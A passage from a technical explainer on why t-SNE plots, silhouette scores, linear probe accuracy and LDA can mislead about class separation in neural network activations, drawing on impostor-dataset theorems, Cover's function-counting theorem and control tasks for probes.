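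The size of the datasets may partly explain these failures. All five have more than about 20,000 points, the limit up to which the usual settings satisfy Linderman and Steinerberger's second condition. But one of the alternative algorithms sets the initial step size and the length of early exaggeration automatically, and it did not help either. Because a typical plot of a layer has only a few thousand points, we can't tell from these failures how often such a plot misses clusters. Still, they show that a plot without clusters is weak evidence that the data has none.

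Yang and colleagues also checked the conditions of both theorems on nine datasets, and none fully satisfied either theorem's conditions. At a perplexity of 30, Linderman and Steinerberger's first condition failed for about 10% of the same-cluster pairs in a collection of object photographs, 46% in a sample of 10,000 handwritten digits, and 92% in two artificial crescents. This is unsurprising because, at ordinary perplexities, t-SNE assigns almost no probability to most pairs of points in a large cluster.

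t-SNE can still produce a good plot when the data don't meet these conditions. Handwritten digits don't meet them, yet they are a standard example of t-SNE working well. The theorems describe one situation in which t-SNE must work, but they don't explain why it often works in others.

When a t-SNE plot lacks the expected clusters, an analyst can check whether they were already missing from the neighbour probabilities or were lost when t-SNE arranged the points in the plane. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) calculates two numbers from the neighbour probabilities. A point's precision is the share of its neighbour weight that goes to points with its own label. Its recall is the share of its own class to which it has any link. If precision is low, the neighbour probabilities already mix the classes, and no arrangement in the plane can undo that. If both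 numbers are high but the plot shows no clusters, the clusters were lost in the arrangement.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam and colleagues took up the second question, whether clusters on the plot imply clusters in the data. Their main results rest on a simple fact, which Lee and Verleysen had also studied: adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE unchanged. In the formula for the neighbour probabilities, the constant becomes a common factor:

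exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²)

The same factor multiplies every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels, and p(j|i) stays as it was.

The cancellation works for any width σᵢ, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value as before. The rest of the algorithm uses only these probabilities, so t-SNE produces the same plot if it starts from the same positions.

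The distances themselves can look very different afterwards. Suppose that any two points of the same class have a squared distance of 1, and any two points of different classes have a squared distance of 4. Now add 100 to both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between classes | 4 | 104 |
| Distance within a class | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between classes | 2 | 10.20 |
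| Bell-curve height within a class, relative to between classes (width 1) | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |

A point's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to its own class and b is its mean distance to the nearest other class. The dataset's score is the average over its points. Before the change, a is 1 and b is 2, which gives a score of 0.5. After the change, points of the other class are only about 1.5% further away than points of the same class, but t-SNE still assigns a point of the same class 4.48 times the neighbour probability of a point of the other class.

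Such a dataset always exists. One way to build it is to give each point its own extra dimension and move the point √50, or about 7.07, along it. This adds 100 to the squared distance between any two points, 50 from each point's extra dimension. Bergam and colleagues prove that n − 1 dimensions are always enough for n points.

### Impostor datasets

Their first theorem generalizes this. For any dataset divided into classes of at least two points each, and any fraction greater than 0 and up to 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original score. At every perplexity, t-SNE can come to rest in exactly the same arrangements for both datasets. It comes to rest when the attractions and repulsions on each point balance, so no point moves. Similar theorems hold for two other common measures of cluster separation, the Calinski-Harabasz and Dunn indices.

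A corollary shows that the same plot, with a perfect silhouette score of 1, is an optimal t-SNE arrangement for a series of datasets whose own silhouette scores take every value between 0 and 1. The strength of the clusters on a plot therefore does not indicate their strength in the data.

To build an impostor, Bergam and colleagues calculate the table of squared distances between points, shrink every entry, add 1 to each entry off the diagonal, and find coordinates that have the new distances. They did this with a version of PBMC3k, a public dataset of blood cells, that has 2,638 cells and 50 dimensions. The impostor's t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in the impostor data were much weaker. UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, placed the impostor's clusters differently but separated them about as well as the original's.

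The impostor preserves the order of the distances. If A was closer to B than to C in the original, it still is, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. The clusters on the plot therefore reflect real differences in which points are near each other, but the plot exaggerates the size of those differences. As a result, the silhouette score in activation space could fall from 0.5 to 0.015 between two layers while the plot and the embedding accuracy stay the same.

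Applying PCA before t-SNE, as many analysts do, breaks the exact cancellation because PCA discards some of the dimensions along which the impostor's points differ. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 100 dimensions. Even with PCA, they found series of datasets with similar t-SNE plots and very different silhouette scores.

### Small changes to the distances

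A second theorem shows that, conversely, nearly identical datasets can produce different plots. For any two arrangements of n points that t-SNE can produce, such as one with two clean clusters and one with none, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances agree to within 1%, or any smaller margin. The proof again adds a constant to the squared distances. When the constant is large compared with the original distances, the points in each dataset are all nearly equally far apart, so the two datasets have nearly the same distances.

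In a demonstration, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1%. By choosing the changes carefully, they produced very different t-SNE plots.

This instability arises when the points are already nearly equidistant. If squared distances are 1 within classes and 4 between them, changes of 1% barely affect the neighbour probabilities. If they are 101 and 104, changes of less than 3% can erase the difference between the classes. High-dimensional data often resemble the second case, because many small independent differences add up to nearly the same total for every pair of points. This may well be true of a layer with thousands of units, which one can check by computing the distances.

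### One inserted point

t-SNE can also hide strong clusters, and one additional point may be enough. Bergam and colleagues prove this for a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its neighbour probability to its single nearest neighbour, or divides it equally among several that are tied.

Two datasets with different class separability can become indistinguishable to t-SNE when one point is added to each. In the first dataset, all squared distances are 1, so no division into classes has a silhouette score above 0. In the second, two classes of equal size have squared distances of 1 within classes and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.42. The new point is added at the mean of each dataset. Its squared distance to every other point is just under 0.5 in the first dataset and just under 1 in the second, which makes it the nearest neighbour of every original point in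 both. Each original point then assigns all its probability to the added point, so the two datasets have the same table of neighbour probabilities.

Real plots use a perplexity higher than 1, so the evidence that applies to them comes from experiments. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. After they added one point at the mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot stayed almost the same. Adding a single point had a similar effect on samples of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

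One inserted point can have such a large effect because the data have many dimensions. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the centres are fairly close, a typical point is about 45 from the mean but about 63 from other points, even those in its own cluster. A point at the mean is thus a much closer neighbour than any real one. A natural example would almost never lie there, since it would itself be about 45 from the mean, and Bergam and colleagues describe the insertion as an attack.

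Bergam and colleagues also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They added 220 points, about 10% more, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten random articles. This halved the silhouette score of the articles on the plot. The articles' own vectors had not changed, so their topics were as separable as before, but an analyst who relied on the plot would have concluded that the topics had become much harder to tell apart.

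### Outliers move into the clusters

Distant outliers, by contrast, have little effect on a t-SNE plot. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 outliers to the BBC articles, about one for every two articles, the plot's cluster structure did not deteriorate.

Their last theorem explains part of this. They call a point an outlier of strength α if a hyperplane separates it from all other points with a gap of at least α times the diameter of the rest (or α itself, if that diameter is below 1). Even if the data contain an outlier of strength 1,000, an embedding where t-SNE has come to rest cannot contain one stronger than about 3.27, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. This limit exists because t-SNE gives every point, however remote, a minimum total probability. If the outlier lay very far away on the plot, its similarity to the others would be too small to match this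 minimum, and the attraction would pull it back. In practice, outliers on t-SNE plots rarely had a strength above 0.2, far below the theorem's limit, and some landed in the middle of the other points.

t-SNE can mix a rare class with the others even when the original features separate it. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 features each. Using all 30 features, a hyperplane could separate each fraudulent record from all the regular ones. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the regular ones, but t-SNE mixed them together. Low embedding accuracy for a rare class may therefore reflect how t-SNE treats points far from the rest, and a detector that uses the original features could still find the members of that class.

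### A flat boundary can survive in the impostor

The impostor theorem concerns distances between points and is less informative about flat boundaries. In the example with squared distances of 1 and 4, all points of a class project to the same point on the line between the two class centres. A hyperplane halfway along this line separates the classes with a gap of at least 1.73. Adding 100 to every squared distance does not narrow this gap, because it moves each point along a new dimension of its own and leaves the original coordinates, which define the boundary, unchanged. The silhouette score falls to 0.015, but the classes remain as linearly separable as before.

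A hyperplane can separate the impostor's classes under any labelling, even a random one, because each point has a dimension to itself. No straight line separates the classes in the exclusive-or layout, but a hyperplane separates them perfectly in its impostor. By the theorem, t-SNE produces the same plots for both, so the plot does not show whether the data are linearly separable either.

Separability of this kind is of little use for classifying new points, because each new point adds its own extra dimension, which the fitted boundary does not cover. A boundary in the original coordinates, which all points share, still applies to new points. Whether a linear probe finds that boundary depends on the number of training examples, since the individual displacements can now be much larger than the difference between the classes. The theorem does not determine how probe accuracy changes.

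In a more natural case, a plane can separate two classes almost perfectly even though distances barely distinguish them. Suppose a layer with 4,096 units contains two Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 8 apart. Squared distances average 8,192 within a class and 8,256 between classes, so the silhouette score is only about 0.004. But each centre is four standard deviations from the plane halfway between them, so that plane classifies 99.997% of new points correctly.

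### When ignoring a constant is useful

Bergam and colleagues note that the same invariance may also help t-SNE filter out noise. Suppose every point has a true position, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts each of its 4,096 coordinates. The noise adds about 8,192 to the squared distance between any two points. This amount is nearly the same for every pair, and adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's output. In one of the paper's experiments, the number of dimensions of a two-cluster dataset rises from 250 to 4,000. The distances become more alike, but the plot still shows two clusters.

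Arora and colleagues prove that t-SNE can separate round, bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions even when their centres are only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the points lie about d^(1/2) from their own centre. In 4,096 dimensions, these distances are about 8 and 64. A method that reproduced distances faithfully would show two such clusters as almost completely overlapping balls. t-SNE's exaggeration of the gap helps show whether a layer distinguishes two classes at all, but it is misleading about how far apart the layer places them.

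The filter has limits even when the noise is equally strong for all points. In the example, the added amount varies by about 181 from pair to pair, so it can hide much smaller differences between classes. The difference of 64 in the previous example is well below 181, although the differences across many pairs together still give some indication of the classes.

Noise causes more serious trouble when it is stronger for some points than for others. It adds two terms to each squared distance, one for each point. Point i's own term is the same for every neighbour, so it cancels in i's neighbour probabilities, but the neighbours' terms differ and remain. Points with little noise therefore appear to be close neighbours of every other point, much like the point inserted at the mean. *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025) demonstrates this with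 1,000 points on a circle. With unequal noise and a perplexity of 50, t-SNE broke the circle into several disconnected blobs. Correcting the distances for the noise first restored the circle.

### A limit on any flat plot

Some problems would remain if t-SNE were replaced with another method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions any method needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours far apart. They represent the data as a network with a link between each pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the network if, for some distance r, linked points are closer than r and all other pairs are at least r apart.

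With ordinary straight-line distances, nearly all possible networks of n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions. For 2,000 points that is about 133, counted so that a flat plot has 3. If the method may use other kinds of distance, or if non-neighbours may come somewhat closer than r, the requirement is much lower, but it still grows with the logarithm of n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for datasets of every size.

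A result about nearly all possible networks is weak evidence about real data, because in most of these networks each point is randomly connected to about half of the others. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also study sparser networks, where each point has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension still grows for almost all of these, though slightly more slowly.

They also examine networks with built-in clusters, where links are more common within a cluster than between clusters. If every pair within a cluster is linked and some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours is acceptable in the plot, the required dimension depends on the number of clusters, not the number of points. The number of points matters more when there are fewer links within clusters. If there must be a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours, the required dimension grows with the number of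 points, even when the clusters are as pronounced as possible.

Snoeck and colleagues see no conflict between their result and the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, because the guarantee concerns overall clusters and their result concerns the neighbours of each point. A plot of a layer can thus separate the points into the right clusters even when many of the points next to a given point are not its true neighbours. These false neighbours do not lower a score that counts how many of a point's nearest neighbours on the plot share its class, as long as they come from that class.

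## Why linear classification accuracy differs from separation in activation space

A linear probe works in the full activation space, so it avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot, but its accuracy is still a poor guide to how far apart the classes lie. When there are few examples, a hyperplane can divide points whose labels are random. Even with enough examples to avoid this problem, it can divide classes whose points lie almost as close to the other class as to their own.

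### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

Cover's function-counting theorem extends the earlier example of 31 points in 30 dimensions to any number of points and dimensions. It bears the name of the information theorist Thomas Cover, whose best-known account dates from 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already set out a proof and noted that several others had found versions of it. The number of ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can divide N points in d dimensions into two labelled classes is

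C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. A boundary that need not pass through the origin has one more adjustable number, so d + 1 takes the place of d.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding points one at a time. Take any division of the first N points that a hyperplane can produce. If one of the hyperplanes that produce it also passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and the old division gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives one. Forcing the hyperplane through a particular point uses up one dimension, so the first case covers C(N, d − 1) divisions. Hence

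C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and applying this repeatedly, down to a single point, gives the sum above.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings that a line placed anywhere can separate. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are exclusive-or and its reverse.

For 1,000 inputs and a layer with 4,096 units, the sum contains every term from (999 choose 0) to (999 choose 999). These add up to 2⁹⁹⁹, so C is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is the number of all possible labellings, including random ones. We therefore can't learn anything about the layer from the fact that a probe classifies all 1,000 training examples correctly.

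This remains true well beyond 1,000 inputs. A hyperplane in this layer has 4,097 adjustable parameters and can produce exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points, twice that number. The share falls abruptly around 8,194 points, from more than 99.999% at 7,800 to less than 0.001% at 8,600. In the 30-unit layer of the digit classifier, it falls to half at 62 points. Training accuracy on 2,000 images would therefore be strong evidence in that layer but worthless in one with 4,096 units.

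Real activation vectors may not be in general position, as the theorem assumes. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theorem to data that occupy a small part of the space. If all the vectors lie in a 50-dimensional flat subspace of the 4,096 dimensions, the halfway mark drops to about 100 points. A curved surface can have a higher mark than a flat one with the same number of intrinsic dimensions, because it bends into additional directions. If the data consist of several pieces, the piece that spans the fewest dimensions determines the mark. Counting units can therefore greatly overstate how easily a probe fits random labels. However, real vectors seldom lie exactly in a subspace, and a probe without regularisation can use even tiny variation outside it.

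Cover also asked when training points determine the label of a new point. With 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions, they never do. Hyperplanes can produce every labelling of 1,001 points, so one hyperplane that fits the training labels puts the new point in the first class and another puts it in the second. For random labels in many dimensions, the share of new points left undetermined depends on β, the number of training points per adjustable parameter. The share stays near 100% until β reaches 2, and beyond that it is 1/(β − 1). Reducing it to 10% in this layer would take about 45,000 examples. Probes on real classes need far fewer because members of a class tend to lie on the same side of many reasonable boundaries, which Cover's calculation does not take into account.

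### What LDA does with more dimensions than examples

LDA multiplies the difference between the class means by S⁻¹, the inverse of the pooled covariance matrix S. With 1,000 examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most 998 dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 units, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,098 directions. This makes S singular, meaning it has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by zero.

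In some of the zero-variance directions, all training points of a class have the same coordinate, and the two classes have different ones. Take the points P = (0, 0, 0), Q = (1, 0, 1), R = (1, 0, 0) and T = (1, 1, 1). There are three ways to sort them into two pairs, and each has a direction that collapses both pairs:

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Direction | Scores in class 1 | Scores in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
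| P, Q | R, T | x + y − z | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| P, R | Q, T | z | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| P, T | Q, R | x − y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fisher's ratio is infinite in every row, whichever labels are the real ones.

Software has to work around the missing inverse. One option is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance in the directions where it is positive and ignores the rest. Another is shrinkage, which replaces S with a blend:

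S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance of a unit, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst often chooses by cross-validation. Any λ above 0 gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists. At λ = 1, LDA assigns each point to the nearer class mean if the classes are equally common. A third option, known as naive Bayes or the independence rule, keeps each unit's own variance and sets all correlations between units to zero. *Feature selection in omics prediction problems using cat scores* (2009) calls this "rather radical, yet highly effective".

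Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared the first and third options for two normally distributed classes. They proved that when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of LDA with a pseudo-inverse approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The reason is easiest to see when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The pseudo-inverse keeps about as many directions as there are examples, and these directions are random with respect to the classes. With 100 times as many dimensions as examples, it keeps about 1% of the squared distance between the means, so means that were 4 standard deviations apart are then 0.4 apart. Even the best rule that uses only the remaining directions then classifies just 58% of new points correctly.

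The independence rule performs much better. Its worst-case error depends on K, the largest possible ratio of the biggest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is 1 if the units are uncorrelated. For means 4 standard deviations apart, allowing for correlations, the best possible error is 2.3%. Bickel and Levina's limit for the independence rule is also 2.3% at K = 1, but it rises to 6.8% at K = 5 and 24% at K = 30. They give a K of roughly 30 for a set of leukaemia gene data, on which the independence rule did much better than LDA.

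Their theorem does not guarantee that the independence rule is safe for every layer. If each pair of 4,096 units had a correlation of just 0.1, K would be about 456 and the limit would be 43%. Shrinkage with a moderate λ is often a sensible compromise because it keeps some information about correlations.

### Distinct groups in pure noise

A discriminant plot uses labels to choose its axes, so it can show groups that the data do not contain. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) demonstrated this in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none* with between-group PCA, a relative of LDA that finds the principal components of the class means and projects all the points onto them. These axes capture all the variation among the means but only a fraction of the variation within classes. When there are more variables than classes, the plot can therefore show distinct groups even if none exist.

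A linear projection can show well-separated clusters even when the class labels are random. Suppose 60 points are drawn from a single Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and assigned at random to three classes of 20. The squared distance between two class means is about 2 × 4,096 / 20, or 410, so the means are about 20 apart. In the plane through the three means, the points scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of about 1, so a plot shows three tight, widely separated clusters. With 1,000 points per class, the means would still be about 2.9 apart. LDA with a nearly singular covariance can exaggerate the separation further, since it favours directions in which each class happens to have little spread.

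*Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* shows a milder case with shape measurements of 100 males and 100 females. Splitting the females at random into two groups of 50 did not change an ordinary PCA plot, where a classifier told the two groups apart with 50% accuracy. On a between-group PCA plot, the two groups were slightly separated. First reducing the measurements to four principal components made this false separation smaller and left the classification of males and females about as accurate (75% correct, compared with 74%).

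Rohlf (2020), in *Why Clusters and Other Patterns Can Seem to be Found*, connects the problem to small samples with many variables, which are common when plotting a wide layer. A simple check is to choose the axes with one half of the data and plot the other half. In the 60-point example, new points from all three classes would overlap.

### Two classes that overlap by distance but not by side

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and its activations form two equally common Gaussian classes whose means are 4 apart. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the means. Each mean is 2 standard deviations from this boundary, so 97.7% of new points fall on the correct side.

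As in the earlier example with 4,096 units, distances barely reflect the classes. The squared difference between two random points of the same class averages 2 in each of the 1,000 coordinates, so their mean squared distance is 2,000. For points of different classes, the gap between the class means adds 4² = 16, giving 2,016. Individual squared distances vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 89, more than five times the difference of 16 between the averages.

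| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance | 2,000 | 2,016 |
| Typical distance | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Standard deviation of squared distance | 89 | 90 |

A randomly chosen point is closer to a random point from its own class than to one from the other class only 56% of the time. Nearest neighbours are somewhat more informative. In a sample of 1,000 points, a point and its nearest neighbour share a class about two times in three. The silhouette score is about 0.004.

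The classifier does so much better because it uses a single direction, along which the classes are 4 standard deviations apart. A distance adds up differences along all 1,000 directions, 999 of which contain only noise. In *What are clusters in high dimensions and are they difficult to find?*, Klawonn and Höppner describe how, in many dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. Here, with 1,000 points, the nearest is about 42 away and the farthest about 48.

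t-SNE starts from these distances, so a plot of this layer may mix the classes. Running PCA first would help in this case. The direction between the means has a variance of 5, compared with 1 for every other direction, so PCA would probably keep it. With only 50 dimensions left, squared distances would ideally average 100 within classes and 116 between them, with a standard deviation of about 20. But in a real layer, PCA could discard the direction that matters, as it did for the two parallel lines.

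Real data can also split into two groups along a line without forming clusters in the full space. Boutin and Bradford (2019), in *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data*, start from the observation that real high-dimensional data often form two humps when projected onto a random line. In the full space, points in one hump are not notably closer to each other than to points in the other. Different random lines can also give different groupings. Finding a direction that divides the data in two is therefore weak evidence that the data have one natural division into classes.

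### What held-out accuracy measures

Testing on held-out data removes the false success on random labels. If 250 points from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions are split at random into two classes of 125, the class means lie about 4 apart by chance. Assigning each point to the nearer mean gives about 97.7% accuracy, the same as for the two real classes. On new points, accuracy drops to 50%, while a good boundary between the real classes still gives 97.7%.

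Held-out accuracy measures how well one training procedure found a useful boundary with one amount of data, and its value changes with both. For the two real classes, the approximate expected accuracy on new points is:

| Training examples | Assign to nearer mean | LDA, with pseudo-inverse if needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 53% |
| 100 | 86% | 62% |
| 200 | 91% | 70% |
| 500 | 95% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 96% | barely above 50% |
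| 2,000 | 97% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 97% |

Every row uses the same layer. LDA's accuracy collapses at 1,000 examples because the covariance estimate has almost as many usable directions as there are dimensions, and the variance in some of them is close to zero. LDA divides by these variances, so meaningless directions dominate the result. This is why collecting 500 more examples made the probe worse. Strong shrinkage would prevent this, since at λ = 1 LDA gives the results in the middle column. Those results are better here because the units are uncorrelated. With strong correlations and plenty of data, LDA without strong shrinkage would usually do better.

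A layer's width also affects classification accuracy. With 200 training examples and class means 4 apart, assigning points to the nearer estimated mean gives 97% accuracy in a layer with 100 units, 91% with 1,000 and 79% with 4,096. The best possible accuracy is 97.7% in all three. The differences come entirely from estimating more coordinates with the same data, so they don't show that the narrow layer separates the classes better. Alain and Bengio warn that probes with too many features can overfit so badly that their measurements become meaningless. Early layers of one image classifier they studied had a few million features, so they used a fixed random subset.

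Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the classes lie from the boundary. If the class means move from 10 to 100 standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy rises from 99.99997% to practically 100%, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary test set.

A linear probe can also miss a curved boundary, as it does for the disc inside a ring. In many dimensions, a small difference in spread is enough to cause this. Take two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. A rule based on a point's distance from the mean classifies about 98% of points correctly, because typical distances are 31.6 and 34.8, with standard deviations below 1. The best hyperplane classifies about 51% correctly.

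### Layers lose information while probes improve

Each layer of an ordinary network computes its output from the previous layer alone. If the computation is deterministic, its output cannot contain information about the class that its input lacked. Alain and Bengio state this using the data processing inequality. For a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If X is the class, Y one layer and Z the next, then the next layer has at most as much information about the class. Yet probe accuracy often rises with depth, as it did in their image classifiers.

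Classes that no linear rule can separate at the input can become linearly separable in a later layer. Suppose the input is −2, 0 or 2, each equally likely, and 0 is red while the other two are blue. No threshold puts both blue inputs on one side and the red one on the other, so the best linear rule classifies two of the three correctly. If two ReLU units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and a third unit adds their outputs, the results are 2, 0 and 2, and a threshold at 1 classifies all three correctly.

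The last unit no longer distinguishes −2 from 2, so information about the input has fallen from 1.58 to 0.92 bits. Information about the class was 0.92 bits at every step, and only its form has changed. Probe accuracy depends on how much class information there is and how easily a linear rule can use it. When accuracy rises from one layer to the next, it is because the information has become easier for a linear rule to use.

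A rise in linear classification accuracy does not always come from training. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) prove in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights can make two sets linearly separable with high probability. A fair comparison therefore requires running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

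### Control tasks

A probe can do well on held-out data by memorising something the training and test sets share, though not by memorising individual examples. In language data, for instance, the same words occur in both sets, so a probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is usually a verb and do well on new sentences, even if the layer represented nothing about grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random word labels to measure how well a probe can memorise. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, using English text labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each distinct word gets one random tag, drawn according to how common the tags are in the real data, and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising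 the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

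All four probes are similarly accurate on the real tags. The larger network was almost as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but Hewitt and Liang found that it did not reliably increase selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and fewer training sentences worked better for this task.

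The less selective probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that the model may not represent.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer is closer to the input and seems to make words easier to recognise, which may explain its small lead in accuracy. An untrained network scored 96.3%, so ELMo's training would seem to have achieved very little if judged by accuracy alone, but the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

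Critics agreed that probes need a baseline but questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task quite unlike real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples gets a worse score, and the paper argues that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

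*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, contradicted other evidence. Its probe, which prompts a language model for answers, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. That assumption is doubtful because a layer that represents word identity well makes random tags easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt that high accuracy reflects a property of the layer, but it does not prove that the layer lacks that property.

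Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original design to part-of-speech tags, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check. The best control depends on which shortcut the analyst suspects. To compare layers in an image classifier, for example, the analyst might assign random labels to camera types or backgrounds that appear in both the training and test sets.

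### When a network does not use what a probe can find

Even a selective probe can decode a property that the network never uses. Suppose a layer has two units, one that tracks an animal's shape and one that tracks the background colour. If the next layer gives the colour unit a weight of zero, a probe can still recover the background colour perfectly, but changing that unit would never alter the network's answer.

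Testing whether the network uses a direction therefore requires an intervention. In the example with two Gaussian classes, an analyst could remove the direction between the means from every activation vector and run the remaining layers. The mean squared distances within and between classes would hardly change, both becoming 1,998, but a linear probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. If the network's answers stay the same, later layers probably did not depend on that direction. If the answers change, the direction matters, though it may also encode other properties, and the edit may have produced activations the network doesn't normally encounter.

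*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which inserts a hidden state from one run of a language model into another, will lead to the right answer. The label therefore records the state's effect on the model's output. A probe could still score well just by recognising the state's position in the model's reasoning, because states from early positions succeed more often.

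The paper uses two control tasks. One gives all states from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, so position no longer helps to tell success from failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.263 in the Qwen model and slightly larger, 0.284, in the Llama model. This is good evidence that the states differ in a way that predicts the effect of patching, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the same difference when it isn't patched.

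### Embedding accuracy and probe accuracy compared

A layer's embedding accuracy can be higher or lower than its probe accuracy. In the table, embedding accuracy comes from LDA on the plotted points unless stated otherwise, and probe accuracy is measured on held-out data.

| Embedding accuracy relative to probe accuracy | Case | On the t-SNE plot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Exclusive-or clusters in their original plane, with matching islands side by side on the plot | 100% | at most 75% |
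| Higher | Clear clusters in thousands of dimensions, but few labelled examples | can be near 100%, because unlabelled points help to form the islands | lower, because the boundary is poorly estimated |
| Higher | Disc inside a ring, with a nearest-neighbour classifier on the plot | near 100% if there is a clear gap | poor |
| Equal | Two tight clumps far apart | near 100% | near 100% |
| Equal | Two equally common classes with random labels | near 50% | near 50% |
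| Lower | Two Gaussians 4 apart in 1,000 dimensions, with 10,000 examples and no PCA before t-SNE | probably lower, because neighbours are only mildly informative | 97 to 98% |
| Lower | Four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, with matching islands on opposite corners of the plot | 50% | 100% |
| Lower | A rare class of outliers that t-SNE mixes with the other points | low for that class | can be high with enough examples |

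## Measurements on image networks

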